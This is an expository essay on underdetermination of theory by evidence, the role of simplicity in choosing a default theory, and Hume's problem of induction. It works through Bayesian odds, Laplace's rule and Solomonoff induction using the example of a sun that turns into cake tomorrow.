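# Underdetermination of theory by evidence and the role of simplicity in choosing a default theory

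## What it means for evidence to leave a theory undecided

Theory is underdetermined by evidence when the evidence does not settle which of several theories to believe. Philosophers of science have argued for over a century about how often this happens and how much it matters. People rarely respond by suspending judgement. They choose one of the surviving theories as a default to believe or work with in the meantime, often because it is simpler than its rivals.

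The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* starts with a shopping trip. Someone has spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. Six oranges would cost twelve dollars, so the shopper did not buy six. But one orange and eight apples come to ten dollars, and so do two and six, three and four, and four and two. If the shopper bought some of each, the total leaves four possible purchases, and no amount of staring at the total will get that down to one. (Counting the fruit would. The four bags hold nine, eight, seven and six pieces.)

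### Failed predictions and rival theories

Two different claims go by the name of underdetermination, and people often run them together.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science writing in the early twentieth century, examined what happens when a prediction fails. A theory predicts almost nothing observable without auxiliary assumptions about things like how the instruments work and what else is nearby. So the prediction follows from the theory T together with auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on. If the prediction turns out false, at least one of these must be false, but logic alone does not determine which.

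Duhem's example was an experiment by Foucault on the speed of light. The theory of the day implied that light should travel faster in water than in air if it is a stream of particles, and slower if it is a wave. Physicists took Foucault's result to show that it travels slower. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Foucault saw a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one, and inferring the speeds from the spots requires further assumptions. Duhem thought that physicists who cared enough about the particle theory could have built a system of optics on it that agreed with Foucault's result.

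Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025), stresses that Duhem relied on the "good sense" of scientists to tell them when they have gone on repairing a theory for too long. His model was Jean Biot, who defended the particle theory of light through repeated repairs and eventually gave it up. Duhem also admitted that good sense is vague and not equally clear to everyone. Two physicists could therefore disagree about when to stop repairing a theory, without either making a mistake in logic.

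The other claim is that two or more rival theories can fit the same evidence, as the four bags of fruit do, even when no prediction has failed. Duhem saw this too. Even if Foucault had refuted the particle theory outright, it would not follow that light is a wave, because light might be some third thing that nobody had thought of. Someone could know which assumption to blame for a failed prediction without knowing whether other theories fit the evidence, or the reverse. The two problems overlap in practice because a repaired theory is itself a rival, so the particle theory with a new assumption about water competes with the wave theory.

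### Temporary and permanent underdetermination

Underdetermination can be temporary or permanent. It is temporary when the current evidence doesn't decide between theories but later evidence could. For example, everything observed so far is consistent with the hypothesis that the sun will turn into cake tomorrow, but tomorrow's observations could rule it out. Underdetermination is permanent when no possible evidence could end it. The clear cases are empirically equivalent theories, which give the same probability to every possible observation. For instance, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed.

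*Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) notes that an observation that would decide between theories may exist in principle but be out of reach for beings like us. In other cases, people can collect as much evidence as they like, but not the kind that would decide the question. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes uncertainty that shrinks as a sample grows from uncertainty that does not. His basic example of the second kind is missing answers. Suppose 1,000 patients get a questionnaire, 800 reply, and 480 of those have recovered. The recovery rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the other 200 recovered, to 68%, if all of them did. Sending out 100,000 questionnaires with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. Tracking down the people who did not reply would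 narrow it, so the underdetermination is still temporary.

Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, call exact equivalence "strong" underdetermination and use "permanent" for theories whose predictions differ but can be arbitrarily close. They compare, for example, a theory of massless particles with a family of theories in which the particles have some small mass. An experiment can exclude every mass above a certain limit, but smaller masses always remain. So a measurement may distinguish the massless theory from any one member of the family, but no measurement distinguishes it from all of them.

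Tulodziecki doubts that distinguishing temporary ties from permanent ones is much use. Whenever new evidence breaks a tie, someone can restore it by adjusting the losing theory's auxiliary assumptions, so temporary ties can keep recurring forever. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued instead that theories that look equivalent now may not stay that way, because auxiliary assumptions and instruments change. Both points seem right about theories taken alone, but they are much weaker if one compares whole packages, each made of a theory and a stated set of auxiliary assumptions. Two such packages either match in all their predictions or they don't. Someone who swaps in a new assumption has produced a new package, and one can ask how plausible that package was to begin with.

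### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Probability theory has a way of keeping "how plausible to begin with" apart from "how well it fits the evidence". The prior probability of a theory A, written P(A), is how probable someone holds it to be before counting the evidence E. The likelihood, P(E | A), is the probability that A gives to E. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of A once the evidence is in:

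P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) / P(E)

Write the same line for a rival B and divide one by the other. P(E) cancels, which leaves the odds form:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The posterior odds of A over B equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence given A divided by its probability given B.

In the fruit example, let A be the hypothesis that the bag holds eight apples and one orange, and B the hypothesis that it holds two apples and four oranges. A neighbour who knows the shopper's tastes thinks A is three times as probable as B. Someone then reaches into the bag without looking and pulls out an orange. The chance of that is 1/9 if A is true and 4/6 if B is true, so the Bayes factor for A over B is 1/6, and the odds of A against B fall from 3 to 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. The neighbour should now think B is twice as probable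 as A.

Now suppose the neighbour gets the receipt instead of an orange. The receipt shows a total of ten dollars. Both bags cost exactly ten dollars, so that total has a probability of 1 whichever bag it is. The Bayes factor is 1/1 = 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

**Whenever two theories give the evidence the same probability, the odds between them stay at their prior value.** That probability need not be 1. If A and B both give the evidence a probability of one in a thousand, the factor that multiplies the odds is still 1. For empirically equivalent theories, this holds for every possible observation, so two people who start with odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 will keep those odds however much evidence they gather. For temporarily underdetermined theories like the cake hypothesis, it holds until someone makes an observation to which the theories give different probabilities.

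This is more awkward because priors are harder to agree on than likelihoods. Titelbaum (2024) explains that the content of a hypothesis can fix its likelihoods (the contents of bag A fix the 1/9), whereas priors are just the credences a person starts with. When the Bayes factor is 1, the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The odds between A and B also leave open whether both are false, which was Duhem's worry about the third theory of light.

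### Compatible is weaker than equally supported

Even when many theories fit the evidence, the evidence may still give reason to prefer some of them. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, thought that a good deal of philosophy and sociology of science had wrongly concluded otherwise. He granted that indefinitely many conflicting theories logically entail any finite body of evidence. But a theory can be compatible with the evidence, entail it, explain it, or be supported by it, and neither compatibility nor entailment is enough for explanation or support.

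Laudan's main target was W. V. O. Quine, who extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge and wrote that any statement can be "held true come what may". Laudan replied that one can easily do this by deleting whichever auxiliary assumptions led to the failed prediction. The theory is then compatible with the evidence, but it can no longer explain the other things those assumptions helped it to explain, and it loses the support that came from explaining them. The dramatic conclusions drawn from underdetermination require showing that every theory is as well supported as any of its rivals, which Laudan pointed out would make the flat-Earth theory as well supported as the round-Earth theory. He thought the more modest claim, that each theory has *at least one* equally well supported rival, might be true, but he did not think Quine had given any argument for it.

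Roughly, a theory is compatible with the evidence if it gives the evidence any probability above zero. The evidence supports two theories equally if they give it the same probability. A theory that gives the evidence a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.0009 are both compatible with it, but the evidence favors the first by a Bayes factor of 1,000.

Defenders of Quine reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the rules of good reasoning Laudan uses to rank theories are themselves among our beliefs, and so are open to revision like the rest. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a standard for judging theories that is independent of our beliefs, but it doesn't show that the flat Earth theory is as well supported as the round Earth theory.

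Laudan's argument eliminates rivals that are merely compatible with the evidence, but not those that match it as well as the theory does. He noted that for Bayesians, two theories with the same confirming instances can end up unequally probable because their priors differed. But if the Bayes factor is 1, the inequality comes entirely from the priors, and the evidence doesn't favor either theory.

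### Measures of simplicity

For those remaining cases, the usual proposal is that the simpler theory deserves the higher prior. "Simpler" can mean several things:

- having fewer or more concise basic laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls elegance;
- postulating fewer *kinds* of thing;
- postulating fewer individual things, of whatever kind;
- having fewer adjustable numbers, meaning numbers that the theory leaves open and that people set by fitting it to data;
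- resting on fewer independent assumptions;
- having a shorter description length, meaning that a shorter computer program, in a chosen programming language, produces its predictions.

A theory can be simpler in postulating fewer things but more complicated in its laws or explanations. Astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone had seen it, adding an object to avoid complicating the laws of motion. *Ockham's Razor* (Sober, 2026) discusses a messier case. In one set of experiments, people took food away if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees adapted by reaching in ways that the people could not see. Chimpanzees may form beliefs about what others see, or they may only learn how to respond to others' behaviour. Everyone already grants that they can represent behaviour, so the behaviour-only account postulates fewer mental capacities. But it needs a new explanation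 for each new experiment, whereas the mind-reading account explains them all in the same way.

Sober also distinguishes two ways people appeal to simplicity. If A explains the facts without B, one can believe A and stay silent about B, or believe A and deny B. Staying silent is safe because "A and B" is true only when A is, so A is never less probable than "A and B". But probability theory alone doesn't make "A and not B" more probable than "A and B", so anyone who denies B needs a further reason.

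Scholars disagree about whether a theory's simplicity is a reason to think it true. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence for truth, and that this is a basic principle that does not rest on experience. Manski finds the word "simplicity" vague and knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

### What "default" can mean

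Part of that dispute depends on what it means to treat the simpler theory as the default. It might mean believing the theory. It might mean only considering it more probable than each rival, which is a weaker commitment. If three theories have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the first is the most probable but still more likely false than true. Or it might mean using the theory to calculate and plan experiments without believing it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen recommends something like this for science in general, where one believes only what a theory implies about observable things. Ease of calculation is a good reason to use a theory, but not a reason to believe it.

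Medicine has a working default. In a standard trial, the null hypothesis is that a new treatment does no better or worse than the existing one, and doctors keep the existing one unless the test rejects that hypothesis. By convention, the test allows a 5% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true and a 10–20% chance of failing to reject it when it is false. Manski objects that the theory of testing gives no reason for these numbers, and that they don't reflect how much patients lose from each kind of error.

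He also argues that one can often do without a default theory. Suppose treatment X would save 90 patients if theory A is true and 20 if theory B is, while treatment Y would save 60 if A is true and 70 if B is. At worst, X would save 50 fewer patients than Y, and Y would save 30 fewer than X. A doctor who follows the "minimax regret" rule, which keeps the worst possible shortfall as small as possible, picks Y without having to decide between A and B.

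## The sun that turns into cake tomorrow

The theory that the sun is a star until tomorrow and then turns into cake fits all astronomical observations so far just as well as the theory that it will remain a star, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. Yet almost everyone believes that the sun will remain a star.

We will be able to see tomorrow whether the sun has turned into cake, which we could not do if the cake stayed hidden inside it forever. But a farmer deciding whether to sow wheat this afternoon can't wait until then. If there is a good reason to expect the sun to still be a star tomorrow, it has to be available to people today.

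The cake is a variant of an example by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who pointed out in 1748 that we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Law (2012), in *Problem of Induction explained simply*, turns Hume's example into a conversation. MacCruiskeen, a scientist, is watching a sunrise when her friend Pluck, who studies philosophy, tells her that there was no good reason to expect it. MacCruiskeen replies that the sun has risen every morning for millions of years. The cake makes the trouble with that reply easier to see, because the theory that the sun is a star until tomorrow and then cake has also been correct every morning for millions of years.

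### Hume's argument

Hume asked what reasoning takes people from things they have observed to things they haven't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a series of premises. For the sun, it goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who expects a star tomorrow because of past observations is assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
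2. An argument for that assumption must either work by reasoning alone, as in mathematics, or draw on experience.
3. Reasoning alone can only establish what nobody can deny without contradiction. A change in the course of nature is not a contradiction. (A sun made of cake is bizarre, but it isn't like a triangle with four sides.) So reasoning alone cannot establish the assumption.
4. An argument from experience goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it already relies on the assumption. Using it here would be circular.
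5. There is therefore no argument for the assumption, and no chain of reasoning leads from the sun's past to its future.

Hume didn't want anyone to stop expecting sunrises. He thought the expectation comes from custom or habit, a kind of natural instinct, and may serve people better than slow and fallible reasoning would. Scholars disagree about whether he also thought the expectation unjustified. To reach that conclusion, he would need a further premise, that an inference is justified only if a chain of reasoning supports it. Don Garrett and David Owen read Hume as doing psychology, explaining what produces such inferences without judging whether they are justified. Most readers, though, have taken him for a sceptic about induction, and the sceptical argument is the one that needs an answer, whether or not Hume made it.

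### The same in which respect?

Granting Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past does not settle what to expect. A 39-year-old has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but should not expect to be under 40 on the next one.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point famous in 1955 with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time *t*, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined before *t* is both green and grue. People can use the same pattern of inference to conclude that all emeralds are green or that all emeralds are grue, but if all are green, the first one dug up after *t* will be green, and if all are grue, it will be blue.

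One can do the same with the sun. Something is a "starcake" if it is a star until tomorrow and cake from then on. The sun has been a starcake every day so far, so someone who expects it to remain what it has always been may expect it to turn into cake tomorrow.

A natural objection is that "grue" and "starcake" are illegitimate because their definitions mention a date. Goodman replied by introducing a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word that needs a date, because it means "grue if observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise". Which words need a date therefore depends on which words one starts with. Some vocabularies may well suit the world better than others, and most people who think about grue end up believing something like this. But past observations don't show which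 vocabularies those are, since every green emerald observed before *t* was also grue.

### Counting the days without cake

The third step of Hume's argument leaves open the possibility that reasoning alone, though it can't show that the cake theory is false, might show that it is improbable. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, thinks it plausible that Thomas Bayes was partly trying to answer Hume when he worked on probability. Richard Price, who annotated Bayes's essay after Bayes died, discussed a person newly brought into the world who watches one sunrise after another and works out the odds of the next.

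The cake theory is really a family of theories, one for each date. Number the days from 1, give a prior probability of 1/2 to "never cake", and spread the other 1/2 over the dates, so that

P(cake on day N) = 1/2 × 1/(N(N + 1))

This gives 1/4 to day 1, 1/12 to day 2, 1/24 to day 3 and so on. The weights 1/(N(N + 1)) add up to 1, because each equals 1/N − 1/(N + 1), so everything in the sum after the first 1 cancels.

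Now let n days go by without cake. That refutes every hypothesis that named one of those days. The dates still to come had a combined prior of 1/2 × 1/(n + 1), and "never" had 1/2. Dividing by the total gives

P(never | n cakeless days) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1))) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

and, for the very next day,

P(cake on day n + 1 | n cakeless days) = 1/(n + 2)²

| Cakeless days so far | Never cake | Cake on the next day | Odds of "never" against "day 1,000" |
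|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1,001,000 to 1 |
| 8 | 9/10 | 1/100 | 1,001,000 to 1 |
| 98 | 99/100 | 1/10,000 | 1,001,000 to 1 |
| 998 | 999/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,001,000 to 1 |

The last column doesn't change. While both hypotheses survive, the odds of "never" against "day 1,000" stay at 1,000 × 1,001 to 1, where they stood before the first morning. The middle columns seem to support induction, since "never cake" climbs towards certainty as the days pass and the probability of cake the next morning shrinks even faster. But the cakeless mornings eliminate rivals to both hypotheses, so they raise the probability of both by the same factor. By the evening of day 999, both probabilities have nearly doubled, "never" from 1/2 to 1,000/1,001 and "day 1,000" from about one in two million to about one in a million.

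The essay *Justifying Induction* considers the hypothesis that the sun will rise on each of the next 10,000 days. If the sun rises tomorrow, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of that hypothesis, but it raises the probability of "it will rise tomorrow and then never again" by exactly the same factor. The update therefore doesn't show that induction must work, although it can seem to.

de Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, describes Bayesian learning as deletion. Evidence strikes out the possibilities that it rules out, and the rest keep their proportions. De Canson's example is someone wondering whether bread will nourish her on two occasions. There are four possibilities: both times, only the first, only the second, or neither. If she gives each of them 1/4 and then finds that the first loaf nourished her, she should give 1/2 to the second. If she had started with 1/3 for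 "both times" and 1/6 for "only the first", she should now give 2/3 to the second. In each case she had fixed the ratio between "bread continues to nourish" and "bread stops" before she ate anything.

A bad enough prior can therefore survive any number of normal sunrises. Suppose someone has always given a probability of 0.99 to the sun turning into cake on tomorrow's date and 0.01 to it never doing so. Both hypotheses gave a probability of 1 to every observation so far, so the odds in favour of cake are still 99 to 1, as they were at the start. If this person had also put a little probability on earlier dates, the past would have made them slightly *more* confident of cake tomorrow. Their prior is absurd, but for reasons other than the evidence from past mornings.

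Past mornings do count against a different prophet, who wakes up every day 99% sure that the sun will turn into cake that day. Suppose this prophet began by giving "never" a one-in-a-million probability. Three cakeless days raise that probability to about 1/2, and a fourth raises it to 99%. Past mornings don't count against a prophet who named tomorrow's date from the start, because that prophet has not yet had a prediction fail.

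### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied probability to the sunrise, and his result doesn't seem to depend on anyone's opinion about dates. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls, notes its colour and puts it back. If every proportion is equally probable beforehand, and w of the first n balls are white, the probability that the next is white is (w + 1)/(n + 2). With 90 white balls out of 100, it is 91/102, or about 0.89. By the same formula, if the sun has been a star on all n days so far, the probability that it will be a star on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

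That is the same fraction that "never cake" has in the table, but here it is the probability of a much weaker claim, that there will be no cake on the *next* day. After 98 starry days, Laplace's rule gives cake tomorrow a probability of 1/100, compared with 1/10,000 in the table. It also gives "never" a probability of zero, because the probability of getting through m more days is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls towards zero as m grows. After 98 days, the sun has only an even chance of lasting another 99 days.

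The two calculations are closely related. On Laplace's prior, the probability that the first cake arrives on day N is exactly 1/(N(N + 1)). The table therefore shows what happens when someone gives half their initial belief to Laplace's urn and half to a law without exceptions. The half given to the law lets them become nearly certain that the cake will never arrive, which Laplace's prior alone does not allow.

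Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of cake, whatever it is, is the same every day. It follows that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a natural way of making Hume's assumption precise. Assuming a constant chance rules out the view that tomorrow is special. The rule is useful to people who have already decided to treat the days alike, but it gives someone who expects cake tomorrow no reason to do so.

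### "Induction has worked so far"

MacCruiskeen could answer Pluck by pointing to induction's track record. People have always extrapolated from experience, and it has usually gone well. Hume's fourth step is supposed to rule out this answer as circular.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this difficulty to Occam's razor, the rule that among hypotheses which fit the evidence equally well, one should prefer the simpler. In *A Priori*, Yudkowsky (2007) points out that someone who trusts the razor because it has worked in the past needs to say what is wrong with the hypothesis that it works until 8 October 2007 and then stops. At the time, that hypothesis fitted all the evidence. The obvious objection was that it is more complicated, but that objection relies on the razor. The razor did not stop working on that date, but the hypothesis can always be restated with a later one.

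Some philosophers think this sort of circle is harmless. James Van Cleve and David Papineau distinguish an argument that has its conclusion among its premises from one that merely *uses* the rule it is meant to support. On their view, if induction is reliable, people can use it to reach justified beliefs, including the belief that it is reliable, without first proving that it is. They can add that even deductive logic can't be defended without using its own rules. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that *p* is true and that *p* implies *q*, but declines to conclude *q*. Achilles keeps adding premises, and the tortoise accepts each one but still won't draw the conclusion.

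The best objection is that bad rules can pass the same test. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a crystal gazer who looks into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing will work, and sees that it will. He also described a rule of counterinduction, which says to expect the opposite of what has usually happened. Counterinduction has usually failed, so someone following the rule should expect it to succeed next time. Papineau concedes that the inductive defence of induction won't persuade a sceptic and was never meant to. It is a consistency check that people can run on a method they already trust. That seems right, but a method that says to extrapolate until tomorrow and then expect cake also passes the check when someone who trusts it runs it.

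Yudkowsky's answer is to stop trying to persuade an imaginary doubter who accepts nothing, just as one cannot argue a rock into having a mind. He asks instead why brains that prefer simple hypotheses get things right, and answers that the universe is orderly enough for short explanations to exist. He says he does not know why it is orderly. This reasonably explains why the razor has worked so far, but it gives us a reason to expect the sun to be a star tomorrow only if the universe stays orderly.

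### Laws as explanations

If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, people suspect that it is biased. The philosophers David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster reason in the same way about nature. They argue that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the sun had behaved so steadily for no reason. A law of nature explains the steadiness better than chance does, and that law would also apply tomorrow.

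But a law that holds only until tonight would explain the past equally well. Foster replies that such a law would be more mysterious than one that holds at all times, because we would want to know why it stops. Many people share this intuition, but it doesn't justify any expectation about tomorrow unless a law's mysteriousness affects how probable it is.

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, tries to supply one. He starts from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. The familiar problem is that the answer depends on how one lists the alternatives. Suppose the sun is either a star or a cake each day. If one gives every possible *sequence* of days the same probability, the probability of a star tomorrow is 1/2 however many starry days have gone before, as with tosses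 of a fair coin. Past days then give no evidence about tomorrow, as the sceptic claims. If one instead gives every possible *chance* of a star the same probability, Laplace's rule follows, and each starry day makes a star tomorrow more probable.

Huemer proposes applying the principle to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. In his example, someone drew a marble from a bag that held red, blue or green marbles, or some mixture, and then made sure that a lamp was on if the marble was red and off otherwise. The marble's colour explains the state of the lamp and not the other way round, so one should give each colour a probability of 1/3. The lamp is then on with probability 1/3, rather than the 1/2 that one would get by treating on and off as equally likely.

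In the same way, if a physical process has some fixed chance *c* of producing outcome A each time, then *c* explains the outcomes. So one should give equal probability to equal ranges of *c* between 0 and 1. The probability of i A's in a row is the average of cⁱ over that range:

P(i A's in a row) = ∫₀¹ cⁱ dc = 1/(i + 1)

The probability of i A's in a row is 1/(i + 1), and the probability of i + 1 A's in a row is 1/(i + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next symbol is an A after i A's, which is (i + 1)/(i + 2). This is Laplace's rule. After 98 A's in a row, the next symbol has a 99% probability of being an A.

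Huemer recognizes that this gives exact laws a probability of zero, since "*c* is exactly 1" is a single point in a continuous range, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Yet he thinks scientists can reasonably become confident of exact laws. His suggested repair gives 1/4 to "A must happen", 1/4 to "A cannot happen", and spreads the remaining 1/2 evenly over the chances in between. The probability that A must happen is then (i + 1)/(i + 3) after i A's and no exceptions, or 98% after 97 of them. But the repair also makes a second A 83% probable after just one, which Huemer finds hard to believe. He suggests ways to lower this figure, such as reserving some probability for there being no law at all.

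The argument also depends on the view that laws govern events. If laws are only summaries of what happens, as Hume and later David Lewis held, then events are more basic than laws, and Huemer's principle leads back to the fair coin. Huemer counts this as a reason to reject the summary view, but someone who already holds that view could equally count it as a reason to reject the principle.

In the cake case, the problem is the assumption that the chance is "fixed". Suppose the sun's chance of being a star is 1 every day until tomorrow, and 0 afterwards. A chance that changes with the date would explain the daily events just as a constant one would, so explanatory priority gives no reason to exclude it. Huemer sets aside predicates like "grue" at the start because sceptics deny that induction is *ever* reasonable, so he only has to show that it sometimes is. This is fair against the sceptic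 he has in mind, but someone who expects cake tomorrow need not be a sceptic. They may agree that the sun obeys a law and that past observations are evidence for it, and disagree only about which law it is.

### What astronomers know about stars

An astronomer would explain why the sun will still be there tomorrow using facts about the sun, not the uniformity of nature. The sun is a ball of mostly hydrogen and helium, held together by its gravity, and it shines by fusing hydrogen, of which it has enough for about another five billion years. None of this suggests a way for it to turn into cake by tomorrow. These facts are also a better guide than "expect more of the same", because they imply that the sun will swell into a red giant when the hydrogen in its core runs out.

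Norton builds a theory of induction on answers of this kind. According to his "material theory", there are no universal rules of inductive inference. Particular facts about a subject license particular inferences about it, and facts about birthdays don't license the same inferences as facts about emeralds. Since Hume's problem is to justify a universal rule, Norton thinks it disappears once we give up universal rules.

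Norton takes a similar view of simplicity. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he imagines a line of alternating left and right bird prints on a beach. One bird could have made them, or two one-legged birds could have hopped along one behind the other. Everyone picks the single bird, usually on the grounds that it's simpler. Farther along, a great many tracks criss-cross the sand. One busy bird would again be the simplest cause, but most people now believe in a flock. Norton says people relied both times on their knowledge that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common. In his view, a good appeal to simplicity is always a quick way of referring to background facts like these.

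An appeal to simplicity goes wrong if the background facts behind it are wrong. Isaac Newton had a rule of assigning the same causes to the same effects as far as possible, and one of his examples was the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun. According to Norton, Newton tacitly assumed that hardly anything except burning could produce such intense light. On this view, calling the cake theory "needlessly complicated" would be shorthand for what people know about stars and cakes.

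Critics of Norton object that the facts about stars come from past observations, and that "hydrogen fuses in the sun's core until tomorrow" fits those observations too. Thomas Kelly considers the moment before anyone had learned anything by induction, when people had only particular observations. Norton's theory requires a fact to license any inference beyond those observations, and Kelly objects that no such fact was available. Elliott Sober had earlier argued that people expect sunrises because of planetary theory, not because of a principle of uniformity. But he also thought that particular observations alone could never support beliefs about the future, and he concluded that Hume's scepticism survives even though Hume's argument for it fails.

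Norton's reply is that scientists begin by guessing the facts they need and must later find independent support for those guesses. In a mature science they have found that support, and the results support one another. His main example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, and found in each case that when one capacity for work disappears, another takes its place. Norton compares the search for something further that justifies induction to the search for a vital spirit in living things. Biologists found only a great many ordinary processes, which were enough to explain life.

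This account convincingly explains why astronomers are so confident. But the cake theorist can copy the entire network and add "until tomorrow" to every general statement in it, and the copied statements will support one another as well as the originals do. Norton allows that mutual support can sometimes leave a choice open, and he expects further evidence to favor one theory over another when it can distinguish them. The evidence that would distinguish the copy from the original will arrive only tomorrow. Until then, the astronomer can truthfully say that there has never been any sign of a coming change. That fully answers someone who claims to have evidence for the cake, but it is a weaker reply to someone who asks why a lack of signs in the past should matter to the future.

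### Doing without induction

The philosopher of science Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and concluded that science should not depend on induction. His *The Problem of Induction* argues that a principle of induction would need another principle to justify it, and so on without end, unless one declares it true in advance of experience. Popper thinks calling the principle only probable doesn't help. On his account, scientists propose bold hypotheses, deduce predictions from them and try to refute the hypotheses. Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* explains that when Popper calls a surviving hypothesis "corroborated", he means only that it has passed severe tests.

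The theory that the sun is a star until tomorrow, when it turns into cake, has passed the same tests. Popper can't object that it avoids testing, because it makes a startling prediction for a specific date. Salmon argued that anyone who strictly follows Popper's rules has no basis for making predictions. The farmer with the wheat wants to know about the summer, and a theory's survival so far is only a fact about the past.

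The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, would reject the cake theory before anyone tested it, because it is a bad explanation. He holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, which is also how *The Worldview of David Deutsch* sums up his definition. The cake theory is very easy to vary. One can change the cake to custard, or tomorrow to next Friday, and the theory is no worse, because neither detail explained anything. Changing the strength of gravity in the theory of stars, however, would spoil its explanation of the sun's brightness. Being easy to vary is different from needing a longer computer program to write down, although the two often go together.

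In an interview with Naval, Deutsch gives a real example. When Henry Cavendish measured the constant in Newton's law of gravity, somebody could have proposed that the constant varies across the Earth. Nobody did, because there was no good explanation for why it would, and Newton's theory owed much of its success to being universal. So Cavendish was measuring a number rather than deciding between two theories.

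That describes how scientists behave better than Popper's bare rules do. But it leaves open why a hard-to-vary explanation should be right about tomorrow. If such explanations do tend to be right about days nobody has observed, that is itself a claim about the unobserved, and Hume would ask for an argument for it. If they don't, the farmer has no reason to rely on them. Deutsch's defenders can reply that only the star theory has survived criticism, so the farmer has no other theory to act on. The farmer would struggle to find better advice, but it only makes the star theory a default to work with, and Deutsch thinks science aims at explanatory power rather than probability.

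A Bayesian can still use part of his argument. The cake theory is so easy to vary that it has endless versions, which must share whatever probability one gives to the whole family. No more than 100 dates can each have a probability of 1/100 or more, so the rest must have less. It follows from arithmetic alone that almost every dated cake theory is improbable before anyone looks at the sky. But arithmetic doesn't determine which dates get the large shares, so a person can give nearly all the probability to tomorrow without making an arithmetical mistake.

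## Ranking the cake theory by the length of its description

To rule out a prior that gives nearly all the probability to the cake theory, we need a rule for how much each theory should get. In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule under which a theory's prior probability depends on the length of the computer programs that produce its predictions. Each extra bit of length halves the probability.

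### From programs to predictions

Suppose people record the sun's history as a string of bits, writing 1 for each day it is a star and 0 for each day it isn't. They also choose a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other. Solomonoff's method then has four steps:

1. Treat every program for that computer as a hypothesis about the string. One program prints 1 forever, another prints 9,999 ones and then zeros, and another prints the binary digits of pi.
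2. Give a program that is L bits long a weight of 2^−L.
3. Delete every program whose output contradicts the bits observed so far.
4. To predict the next bit, add up the weights of the surviving programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the total weight of the survivors that print anything next.

In symbols, with x for the bits observed so far,

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

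P(next bit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Here x1 means x followed by a 1. The sum counts only the part of a program that the computer must read to print x, so adding junk at the end doesn't create a new hypothesis.

Each program's weight is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for every bit, so a particular 10-bit program has a weight of 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, get the same weights by treating all programs of some great length equally. Short programs get more weight because more of these long programs are copies of them with different endings. If a 10-bit program ignores whatever follows it, 2^90 of the 100-bit programs are copies of it, whereas a 50-bit program has only 2^50 copies.

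In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang contrasts two ways of generating a history with coin tosses. If the tosses determine the history directly, the past is no guide to tomorrow, as with Huemer's equally probable sequences. Regular histories are much more common if the tosses instead determine a program that produces the history.

The length of the shortest program that prints a string x is its Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov:

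K(x) = the smallest length(p) such that the computer, given p, prints x

A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A typical random string of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself. The shortest program contributes the most to M(x), so M(x) is roughly 2^−K(x). But no algorithm can compute K(x) for every string, partly because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will finish.

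### The price of a date and the price of a cake

A program that prints 1 forever needs only a loop. If tomorrow is day 10,000, a program that changes its output tomorrow also needs that number, which takes 14 bits in binary (10011100010000). The program must also mark where the number ends. In a code Lang describes, four 1s and a 0 indicate that the next four bits give the number's length (14), and then the number follows. This takes 23 bits in total, which divides the weight by about 8.4 million. The instructions for counting the days and changing the output add more bits.

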